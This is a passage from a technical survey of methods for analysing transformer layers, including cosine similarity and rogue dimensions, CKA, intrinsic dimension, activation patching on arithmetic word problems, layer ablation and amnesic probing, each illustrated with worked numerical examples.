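They averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In BERT's layer 11, the average cosine was 0.51, and a single dimension contributed 88% of it. When they removed that dimension and recalculated the cosines, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the originals. In layer 0, removing the top dimension made almost no difference. A curve of raw cosine similarities across BERT's layers therefore reflects the whole vector at the start but largely a single dimension by layer 11.

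These "rogue" dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with meaning. They also influence the model's output less than they influence cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. The mismatch between their influence on similarity and on output was smaller in BERT.

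The remedy they found most effective is standardisation, which replaces each number x in a vector with

z = (x - μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over a large sample of text. Researchers have to calculate both separately for each layer.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first reflects punctuation and equals 48 or 52, and the second reflects the operation and equals 1 or -1. All four combinations are equally common.

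| Cosine between two problems with | Raw vectors | Mean subtracted | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operation, different punctuation | 1.000 | -0.6 | 0 |
| Same punctuation, different operation | 0.999 | 0.6 | 0 |

The raw vectors all look nearly identical. Subtracting the mean fixes that, but the punctuation dimension still has the larger effect because it varies more. Only dividing by the standard deviation gives the two dimensions equal weight. Similarly, subtracting the mean wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions also had exceptionally high variance.

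Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. Standardisation improved the agreement in nearly every layer except the early layers of BERT. After such corrections, the later layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle ones or better. Earlier studies had found that agreement fell sharply near the top. Since this decline did not appear after correction, raw cosine similarities are weak evidence that upper layers lose lexical content.

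Standardisation also amplifies dimensions that contain only noise, and because it works on one coordinate at a time, it can miss a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. A simple check is to report results with and without it. Houghton and colleagues did this for their division of word vectors into word, class and interaction. In the deepest layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, the interaction's share was 23.1% with standardisation and 22.8% without it, so rogue dimensions don't explain that result.

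### Variance and importance

In the toy layer with cards and mowing, the operation was perfectly decodable but had little effect on distances. Suppose a similar layer encodes format, instead of story, as 10 or -10 and problem structure as 1 or -1. The variances are 100 and 1, so structure is still perfectly decodable but accounts for only 1/101, or about 1%, of the total. The 3.2% of variance that Yang and colleagues found within their 15 formats could likewise contain only a little information about the circuits or describe them completely.

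Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran the experiments behind the easy and hard features in *Representation biases*. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. To measure how strongly a layer represented each feature, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature's value and calculated

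R² = 1 - (squared prediction error)/(total variance).

The easy feature's R² continued to grow long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The gap in variance between easy and hard features came partly from the order in which the network learned them. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more dimensions. Among equally difficult features, those present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than those present in 50%.

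In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, the number of possible values a feature had strongly affected how much variance it accounted for near the output. A noun's identity accounted for much more than whether the noun was singular or plural. Word problems have a similar imbalance, since they can be about hundreds of different objects but often need only one of four basic operations. The story could therefore account for most of the variance even in a model that solved every problem.

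A feature could account for little of the variance in a network's representations and still substantially affect its answers. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the representations of one of the small networks along the direction for one feature, which reversed its answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

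The bias doesn't always favour simple features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. In the last layer of the encoder, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance, even after they controlled for string length. Just before the decoder's output, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most. These models were trained to report both features, and their main source of variance changed from structure to surface on the way to the output, the reverse of the usual summary.

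*Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The intermediate results contain everything the calculation needs, but the distances between them reveal nothing obvious about it. Trained networks are probably much less opaque, partly because calculating with encrypted numbers is slow. The paper also warns that a new distance measure won't solve the problem by itself, because ignoring variance entirely would give noise as much weight as information.

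If researchers know the unwanted property, such as format, they can subtract each format's average vector from the representations in that format. This is the test proposed above for Yang and colleagues' circuits. In the example with format and structure, the averages are (10, 0) and (-10, 0). Subtracting them leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), so structure accounts for all the remaining variance.

This works only if every format contains the same mix of structures. If all the texts in the first format were subtraction problems, their average would be (10, 1), and subtracting it would remove the structure along with the format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used a related method to remove the effects of a question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response, and the accuracy of a probe for the type of reasoning fell from 100% to chance. This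 is a strong reason to suspect that the probe relied on format, but if each type of reasoning came from its own source, the correction would also have removed any real difference between the types. Yang and colleagues' circuits avoid this problem because every circuit appears in every format.

Subtracting averages also can't align two formats that encode structure in different directions. If one format encoded the operation on the second axis and another on the third, both would still encode it after the subtraction, but matching problems would not be close together.

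### Pooling and text length

Averaging token vectors can make long texts look alike. Suppose that each token vector consists of a part shared by all tokens, with squared length C, and an individual part with squared length V that is unrelated to the others. Averaging T tokens preserves the shared part but reduces the squared length of the individual part to about V/T. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of about

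C/(C + V/T).

If C is 1 and V is 9, this is 0.10 for single tokens, 0.53 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.92 for texts of 100. A set of long problems with the same equation could therefore seem more similar than a set of short ones even if the layer encoded no information about equations. To avoid this, a researcher can choose random pairs with the same lengths as the matched pairs, or subtract the mean vector first.

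Averaging token vectors can also hide the one word that changes the operation. The two versions of the problem about Jack's and Mary's pens differ in only one name. If each version had 20 different tokens, and the layer 0 vectors of all the tokens had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the averages for the two versions would have a cosine similarity of 19/20, or 0.95. Later layers can spread the effect of the name to other tokens, but an average still gives the same weight to tokens that have nothing to do with the operation.

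In decoders, the marker that many models place at the start of a text can cause a more extreme distortion. Nothing comes before this marker, so its hidden state at a given layer is the same for every text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the length of this hidden state vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in several models, typically within the first few layers, and remained very large through the middle of the network.

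Suppose the marker's vector is (1000, 0), and the nine other tokens average (0, 1) in one text and (0, -1) in another. The averages over all ten tokens are (100, 0.9) and (100, -0.9), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Without the marker, the similarity would be -1. Anyone averaging a decoder's hidden states should therefore leave the marker out, or at least report whether it was included.

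Using only the last token avoids the problem of averaging but creates another. If all the problems end with a question mark, the vectors being compared all come from the same token, and rogue dimensions may respond to that token. The choice of method can also change which layer seems most meaningful. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared how similar 5,000 nouns were in eight models' hidden states with the models' answers in two psychological word tests. For one test, agreement was highest in the early to middle layers when the hidden states came from prompts that focused on a word's meaning, but in later layers when the word's hidden states were averaged over many natural contexts.

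### Comparing one layer with another

Two layers may use different directions for the same information, so researchers can't compare layers 3 and 9 by measuring the distance between a problem's vectors at each. Representational similarity analysis avoids this by correlating the pairwise similarities of items at one layer with those at another. Merchant and colleagues used it to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning, and Gawin compared BERT's vectors with an ideal pattern.

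Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a closely related measure from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. At each layer, the researcher subtracts the average vector from every item and takes the dot products between items. If K(i, j) is the dot product of items i and j at one layer and L(i, j) at the other, the usual linear version is

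CKA = [the sum of K(i, j) × L(i, j)] / √{[the sum of K(i, j)²] × [the sum of L(i, j)²]},

with all sums over every pair of items, including each item with itself. The score lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't change if someone rotates all the vectors of a layer together or multiplies them all by the same number.

In a hypothetical example, three layers represent the same four problems. Layer A encodes format as 10 or -10 and structure as 1 or -1, layer B keeps only the format, and layer C keeps only the structure. Layer A has a CKA of 0.99995 with B, which has lost the structure, but only 0.01 with C, which contains exactly what a solver would need. A high CKA between neighbouring layers therefore doesn't rule out the loss or gain of problem structure between them.

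Kornblith and colleagues let large components count more because a measure that ignored every reversible linear change to a layer, including stretching some directions more than others, would be useless with small samples. When the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items, such a measure can give any two layers the same score. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so this could happen with a set of 500 word problems.

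CKA can be high for unrelated layers when the sample is small. If two layers contained 768 random numbers for each of 40 problems, their CKA would be about 0.95. With so many dimensions and so few problems, the vectors in each layer are nearly at right angles to each other, so the two tables of dot products look much the same. Shuffling the problems in one layer before comparing it with the other gives a baseline for this effect.

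The comparison also depends on the type of similarity measured. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses linear CKA to compare the overall arrangement of items and CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel to compare their close neighbours. Two layers could arrange broad topics similarly but differ in which problems are closest within a topic.

Biases towards easy features also affect these comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to networks that each computed two features. Two networks that had each learned hard features were sometimes less similar to each other by this measure than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Cosine distance and Euclidean distance gave similar results.

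### Intrinsic dimension and the middle layers

Other measures, such as intrinsic dimension, summarise the overall shape of a layer's representations without comparing particular texts. Points along a bent wire, for example, have three coordinates, but distance along the wire is enough to locate each one, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

One way to estimate the dimension is from distances to neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^d, so including twice as many neighbours means increasing the distance by a factor of about 2^(1/d). If the 20th neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, the dimension is about 2, while a ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10.

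Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a more exact version of this method to five decoders, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They used the last token's hidden state from each of thousands of 20-word passages. Intrinsic dimension was only in the tens and had a clear peak. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

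The peak in intrinsic dimension grew during training, and intrinsic dimension stayed low when the researchers shuffled the words. Probe accuracy for sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak, while accuracy for swapped words, swapped clauses and replaced words generally came close to its maximum within the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks a change from superficial to abstract linguistic processing.

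However, their results don't show a steady progression from surface to abstract. Accuracy for word content fell during the peak and then tended to rise again, probably because the upper layers have to prepare a particular next word. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar partial recovery when they tried to identify tokens from the hidden states of other decoders.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the peak. Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found that semantic information was strongest in the valley after the first peak, where intrinsic dimension was low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their own results may differ partly because the earlier study averaged the token vectors and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

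In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of several kinds of model, including BERT and decoders from the Pythia and Llama 3 families, on 32 text classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one, with an average improvement of between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

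This seems to conflict with the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found at 40% to 60% of the depth. But they found no dip for clustering or reranking, which are two of the three kinds of task in Skean and colleagues' study, and the two studies used different models. In both studies, the last layer was often not the best. Neither study's tasks require a model to distinguish problems by their equations.

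Skean and colleagues also measured the entropy of each text's token vectors, the same score Rizwan and colleagues used to measure compression. Pythia's entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, while BERT's stayed high. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of decoders discard noise and keep what is useful. In one Pythia model, their measures of entropy, geometry and stability were all strongly related to task performance across layers.

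A simpler explanation for the entropy dip is the start marker's long vector. If ten token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, making one 100 times as long lowers the entropy from 2.3 to about 0.01, even though the other nine haven't changed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector must have this effect, then tested it in Llama 3 8B. When they blocked the step in the first layer that lengthens the marker's vector, entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

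Across 7,500 school word problems from GSM8K, each model's entropy fell at a fixed layer, whatever the input. In one Pythia model, this was layer 5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that extreme values appear abruptly in one layer. A sudden drop in entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model has just extracted a problem's structure.

Recordings of brain activity give another way to assess the layers. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used the hidden states of six language models and three speech models to predict people's brain responses to podcasts, recorded with brain scans of three people and electrodes in nine. For the language models, the layers that predicted these responses best were 40% to 70% of the way up, and probes for semantic properties were also most accurate around the peak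 in intrinsic dimension. Across the layers of all nine models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well a layer predicted the scans and 0.43 with how well it predicted the electrode signals.

High intrinsic dimension alone did not make features good predictors of brain scans. When Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello increased the intrinsic dimension of random features with no learned knowledge of language, the correlation between predicted and actual scans levelled off at about 0.04. Language-model layers with a lower dimension exceeded 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show what those features are.

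No summary of shape could reveal this, because such summaries don't use labels. One layer might encode the story as 10 or -10 and the operation as 1 or -1, while another encodes the operation as 10 or -10 and the story as 1 or -1. If the problems combine each of two stories with each of two operations, both layers contain the same four points, so their intrinsic dimension, entropy and variance are identical. But the nearest neighbour of the hippopotamus problem is the one about boxes of cards in the first layer and the one about Frank's spending in the second.

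## Changing a layer and watching the output

Probes and distance measurements can't show whether a model uses what a layer contains. In the toy layer with cards and mowing, they would give the same results whether the later layers multiplied the second number by a large weight or by zero. To find out whether the model uses that number, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

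### Copying a hidden state from one run into another

Activation patching needs two problems with different answers. Suppose Larry starts with 5 cookies in both. In one problem he buys 3 more, so the answer is 8. In the other he eats 3, so the answer is 2.

1. Run the model on the buying problem and save its hidden states (the clean run).
2. Run it on the eating problem (the corrupted run).
3. Run it on the eating problem again, but replace one hidden state, such as the last token's after layer 14, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
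4. Repeat step 3 for every layer.

The usual outcome measure is a difference between logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Here, LD is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "2". The patching effect is

effect = (LD patched - LD corrupted)/(LD clean - LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, -4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change LD, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A logit difference of d makes one token e^d times as probable as the other, so "2" was about 55 times as probable as "8" in the corrupted run, and "8" was about 7 times as probable as "2" after patching.

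The method fixes both ends of the resulting curve. At layer 0, the last token is the same question mark in both problems, so patching it has no effect. At the top layer, the next token depends only on the last token's hidden state, so patching it has an effect of 1. The effect must rise somewhere in between, and only the location of the rise is informative. To see what a single layer contributes, researchers can instead copy only what its attention or its small network adds to the hidden state.

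### Moving an operation between word problems

Ziling Cheng, Meng Cao and colleagues applied this method to 3,600 one- and two-step problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025). The problems came from 1,200 templates that a language model wrote in closely matched versions. For example, someone finds seashells and then either finds more the next day or loses some to the tide.

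Cheng, Cao and colleagues located the operation by patching between problems with the same numbers but different operations. They located the numbers and the calculation by patching between problems differing only in their numbers. In the 32-layer Llama-3 8B, the operation appeared at the last token around layers 13 and 14, and the numbers followed at layers 15 and 16. The calculation began at about layer 18, mainly in the small networks. Converting intermediate vectors directly into token scores gave a similar timeline, with words such as "add" becoming prominent at layers 13 and 14.

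They then tested whether they could transfer the operation without its numbers, by copying states from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 - 7. If a copied state contained only the operation, the model should calculate 11 + 7 = 18, which answers neither original problem.

| Answer | What a rise would suggest | Change in its probability as the patch moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Only the operation moved | Rose from layer 13, peaked at 14, fell from 15 |
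| 8 | The operation and the numbers moved | Rose from layer 13 and levelled off by 18 |
| 4 | Nothing moved | Fell after layer 13 |

In a stricter test, the source problem used letters, so its solution was x - y and there were no numbers to transfer. When Cheng, Cao and colleagues copied the model's states from this problem into one that required 5 + 3, the probability of 2 began to rise at layer 13 and exceeded the probability of 8 by layer 15, so the model was now calculating 5 - 3. The transfer worked almost equally well between unrelated templates, and multiplication and division also transferred into addition problems. This is strong evidence that the model represents an operation in a form that works with other stories and numbers, and uses this representation to calculate its answer.

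The patch may still have transferred something simpler than the operation. The published examples of addition and subtraction all ask about the end of the story, so a loss always means subtraction. The patch could have transferred only the information that something was lost, the same shortcut that a probe can use. Problems that ask for the starting amount would test this, because there a loss calls for addition. One published pair also has its labels reversed, so a problem about saving photos to a disk and finding the remaining space is labeled as addition. Such errors would tend to weaken the measured effects rather than create them.

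The two Qwen models went through the same stages, but later in the network.

| Model | Layers | Operation | Calculation begins | Relative depth of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13-14 | 18 | 41-44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18-20 | 22-23 | 64-71% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29-32 | 36 | 60-67% |

The researchers tested two-step problems only on the Qwen models, because Llama-3 8B solved just 16.5% of them. They show the results as curves without assigning layers to the stages, so the timeline is less well established for these problems.

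Llama may have understood the problems despite its low score. Across four models tested on GSM8K, letting the model write out its steps raised the accuracy of final answers by an average of 62.8 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of expressions such as x - y by only 6.7 points. The main obstacle without written steps was therefore calculation.

All these experiments used simple English problems and patched only the last token. They also used decoders that generate answers, so they don't show that BERT has similar stages.

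### Longer problems and other token positions

Qu and Gomes removed two of these limits in Llama-3.3-70B by using longer problems and patching every token of the question. In one experiment, they used 3,763 pairs of problems with matching stories, numbers and lengths, but one problem in each pair needed an extra operation. At one layer, they copied the model's hidden states for the question with fewer operations into the other question, then let the model write its solution.

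This curve has to fall with depth, because replacing every question token at layer 0 is the same as asking a different question, and replacing them after the top layer is too late to affect other tokens. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36, so the model had transferred most of the information about the extra operation to later tokens by then. For pairs that differed only in their numbers, the effect dropped from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. Like the smaller models, this model transferred information about the operation at earlier layers than information about the numbers.

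Qu and Gomes also gave the model a written solution that omitted the extra step, then patched only the solution's last token, using a patch from the problem for which that solution was complete. The patch's effect on the model's readiness to state an answer rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

In a further experiment, researchers switched off 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36. Accuracy on problems that the model normally solved fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off the same number of random heads in other layers. In 91% of the sampled failures, the model understood the problem but used wrong operations or left some out. With random heads off, this was true of 10% of failures. The result ties the choice of operations to these layers, but it doesn't show that the chosen heads were special, which would require a control with other heads from the same layers.

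Irrelevant story details also interfered with the choice of operations there. In some problems, a distracting sentence led the model to a wrong answer. Copying in question states from a version with a harmless sentence fully restored the correct answer's probability up to layer 22, but the effect had dropped to 0.10 by layer 36. A model can therefore have an abstract stage at which story details still cause errors.

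Other studies point to the middle layers, though less precisely. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) patched different categories of words in Hindi and Malayalam maths problems, and patches between layers 5 and 25 restored the correct answer most often. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped hidden states between versions of a model before and after further training. Below layer 12, the difference between the versions was spread over many token positions, including the instructions. From layer 14 on, only the positions after the text mattered. An experiment that patches only the last token could therefore easily miss what the lower layers contribute.

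### Where an operation is worked out and where it arrives

A model may work out an operation at an earlier layer than the one where that information reaches the last token. In "How many cards are left?", the hidden state for "left" might already encode subtraction at layer 8, and attention might copy it to the question mark at layer 13. Patching only the question mark would then detect the copying at layer 13 but miss the earlier step. To find that step, a researcher would have to patch each token separately at each layer.

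How the operation is detected matters too. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied sums such as 306 + 136 in GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer decoder. They applied the model's output step early to the vectors at the last token, to see which token each vector would predict. For additions with large numbers, the plus sign first appeared reliably in the attention output at layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99.

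Yet the operation affected the answer much earlier. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the output from the matching subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. Decoding at early layers can miss information that isn't yet in the model's output format, which may explain the gap of 23 layers. These prompts state the operation explicitly, so the experiment doesn't test how a model infers subtraction from a story.

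### Removing a layer from the network

Another kind of intervention removes a whole layer. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so setting the layer's weights to zero lets the state pass through almost unchanged. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did this to one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

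Removing Qwen's layer 23, or Llama's layer 15 or 18, reduced mathematical accuracy the most, with the worst drops between 60% and 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. The same layers mattered in the pretrained models and in versions with three kinds of further training, so pretraining had already established their importance. There is no such comparison between pretrained and further-trained versions for the BERT that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to produce equations.

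These layers may matter more for calculation than for problem structure. In the patching experiments, Qwen2.5 7B started calculating at layer 22 or 23, while the closely related Llama-3 8B moved the numbers at layer 15 and started calculating at layer 18. Nepal and colleagues also found that almost all the damage at Llama's layer 18 came from removing its small network, which patching had linked to calculation.

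Their sample solutions fit this interpretation. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to find how many hours 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and chose the right operation, dividing 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. One sample can't show how common such errors were. Counting wrong operations and wrong calculations after each removal would test the interpretation.

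The contrast with trivia may also exaggerate how specialised the layers are. If each step of a solution had a 90% chance of being correct after a layer was removed, an eight-step solution would be correct only 43% of the time (0.9^8), while a one-step answer would still be correct 90% of the time.

### Removing information from BERT

BERT doesn't write solutions, so researchers measure how interventions affect other tasks. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical and other properties from BERT-base's vectors just before it predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label.

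The control experiment removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for complete sentences, for which BERT originally reproduced the correct word about 94% of the time.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Correct words after removal | Correct words, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
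| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's output step clearly depends on part of speech, so grammar still matters at the top of the network. A probe could also find phrase boundaries there, but removing them did no harm, so they were not being used at that point, though earlier layers may have used them.

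The result for dependencies is much weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests, because removing 738 of the 768 directions destroys most of the vector, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, so by their criterion this second test gives no evidence that BERT used dependencies.

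Another weakness of the removal method is that repeated removal also makes random changes to the representations, as Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) note in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection and LEACE remove the target information more selectively.

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, compared early and late layers. They call a token a magnet if the angles between its vector and other tokens' vectors predict the lengths of those other vectors. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet's are shorter if the magnet is repelling and longer if it is attracting. In early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the" and full stops.

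The researchers fine-tuned separate BERT models to label parts of speech and to classify sentiment, then set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. They did this to repelling magnets in the early layers in the table and to attracting magnets in the late layers. As a control, they zeroed the vectors of random tokens instead.

| Layer | Sentiment, random | Sentiment, magnets | Part of speech, random | Part of speech, magnets |
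|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 83.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.8% | 85.8% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 76.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 12 | 90.4% | 69.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter more for syntax and late ones for semantics. The effect for early magnets is large, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is specific to magnets or would occur with function words in general. Removing function words that aren't magnets would be a better control.

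The late result for syntax has a more basic problem because the tagging model probably had few or no strong attracting magnets to remove at layers 10 and 11. A model that had lost some tokens' vectors at layer 10 should mislabel at least a few of them, but accuracy was 94.9% in both conditions. The paper gives the original accuracies as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but these seem to be swapped. If so, tagging accuracy at these layers was the same as in the untouched model.

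The drop in sentiment accuracy at the late layers is better evidence, because removing random tokens lowered it much less. But these models had also been fine-tuned for their tasks, and a sentence's sentiment is very different from the structure of a word problem.

### Replacing representations with symbolic ones

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a model's hidden states from explicit symbols instead of removing information from them. They describe an input as a set of fillers, such as words or numbers, each with a role that gives its position in the structure. In 7 - 4, the filler 7 has the role "first number" and 4 has the role "second number".

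Each filler i has a vector f(i), and its role has a vector r(i). The approximate hidden state is

h = W[f(1) ⊗ r(1) + f(2) ⊗ r(2) + ...] + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the result to the model's format. Suppose that 7 is (1, 2), 4 is (3, 1), the first role is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). For 7 - 4, the sum in brackets is a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). For 4 - 7, the rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Simply adding the two number vectors would give (4, 3) for both, losing the order.

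McCoy and colleagues fitted these approximations to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the hidden states for the part of the input that varied with the approximations, at all 25 layers. With the best set of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on every task.

The researchers also edited individual parts of the hidden states. Swapping the roles of two numbers in an arithmetic expression made the model answer the rearranged problem in 97.8% of cases. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

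Editing a token's own hidden states was usually enough to change which word or number the model used. Changing a token's role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited other tokens. So in this model, a word's identity is fairly local while structure is spread over many positions, which is another reason to be cautious about experiments that patch a single token.

The edits changed every layer at once, so they can't show where structure first appears. The structure is also explicit in the tasks, and the researchers specified the possible roles in advance. A word problem would be harder because the model has to work out from the story which quantity to subtract from which.

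### Damaged states and backup layers

Patching may create a hidden state that the model would never produce by itself. If the answer changes, the patch may have disrupted the model instead of transferring useful information. To guard against this in experiments where the model chooses between A and B, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a patch as changing the answer only if A and B still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. A patch that turned the output into nonsense would usually fail this check.

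The transfer tests on word problems are less open to this objection, because they check for a specific new answer predicted in advance. Random damage might make the model stop answering 4 to 11 - 7, but it is unlikely to make the model answer 18. Experiments that set vectors or whole layers to zero have no such predicted answer, so a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret.

A layer may also matter even if changing it has no effect, because other layers can compensate. Suppose that layers 12 and 16 can each supply the operation. The model would fail only if both were removed, so testing one layer at a time would suggest that neither mattered. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes this kind of redundancy in how models recall facts. For word problems, researchers could test for it by patching layers in combination, but a 32-layer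 model already has 496 pairs.
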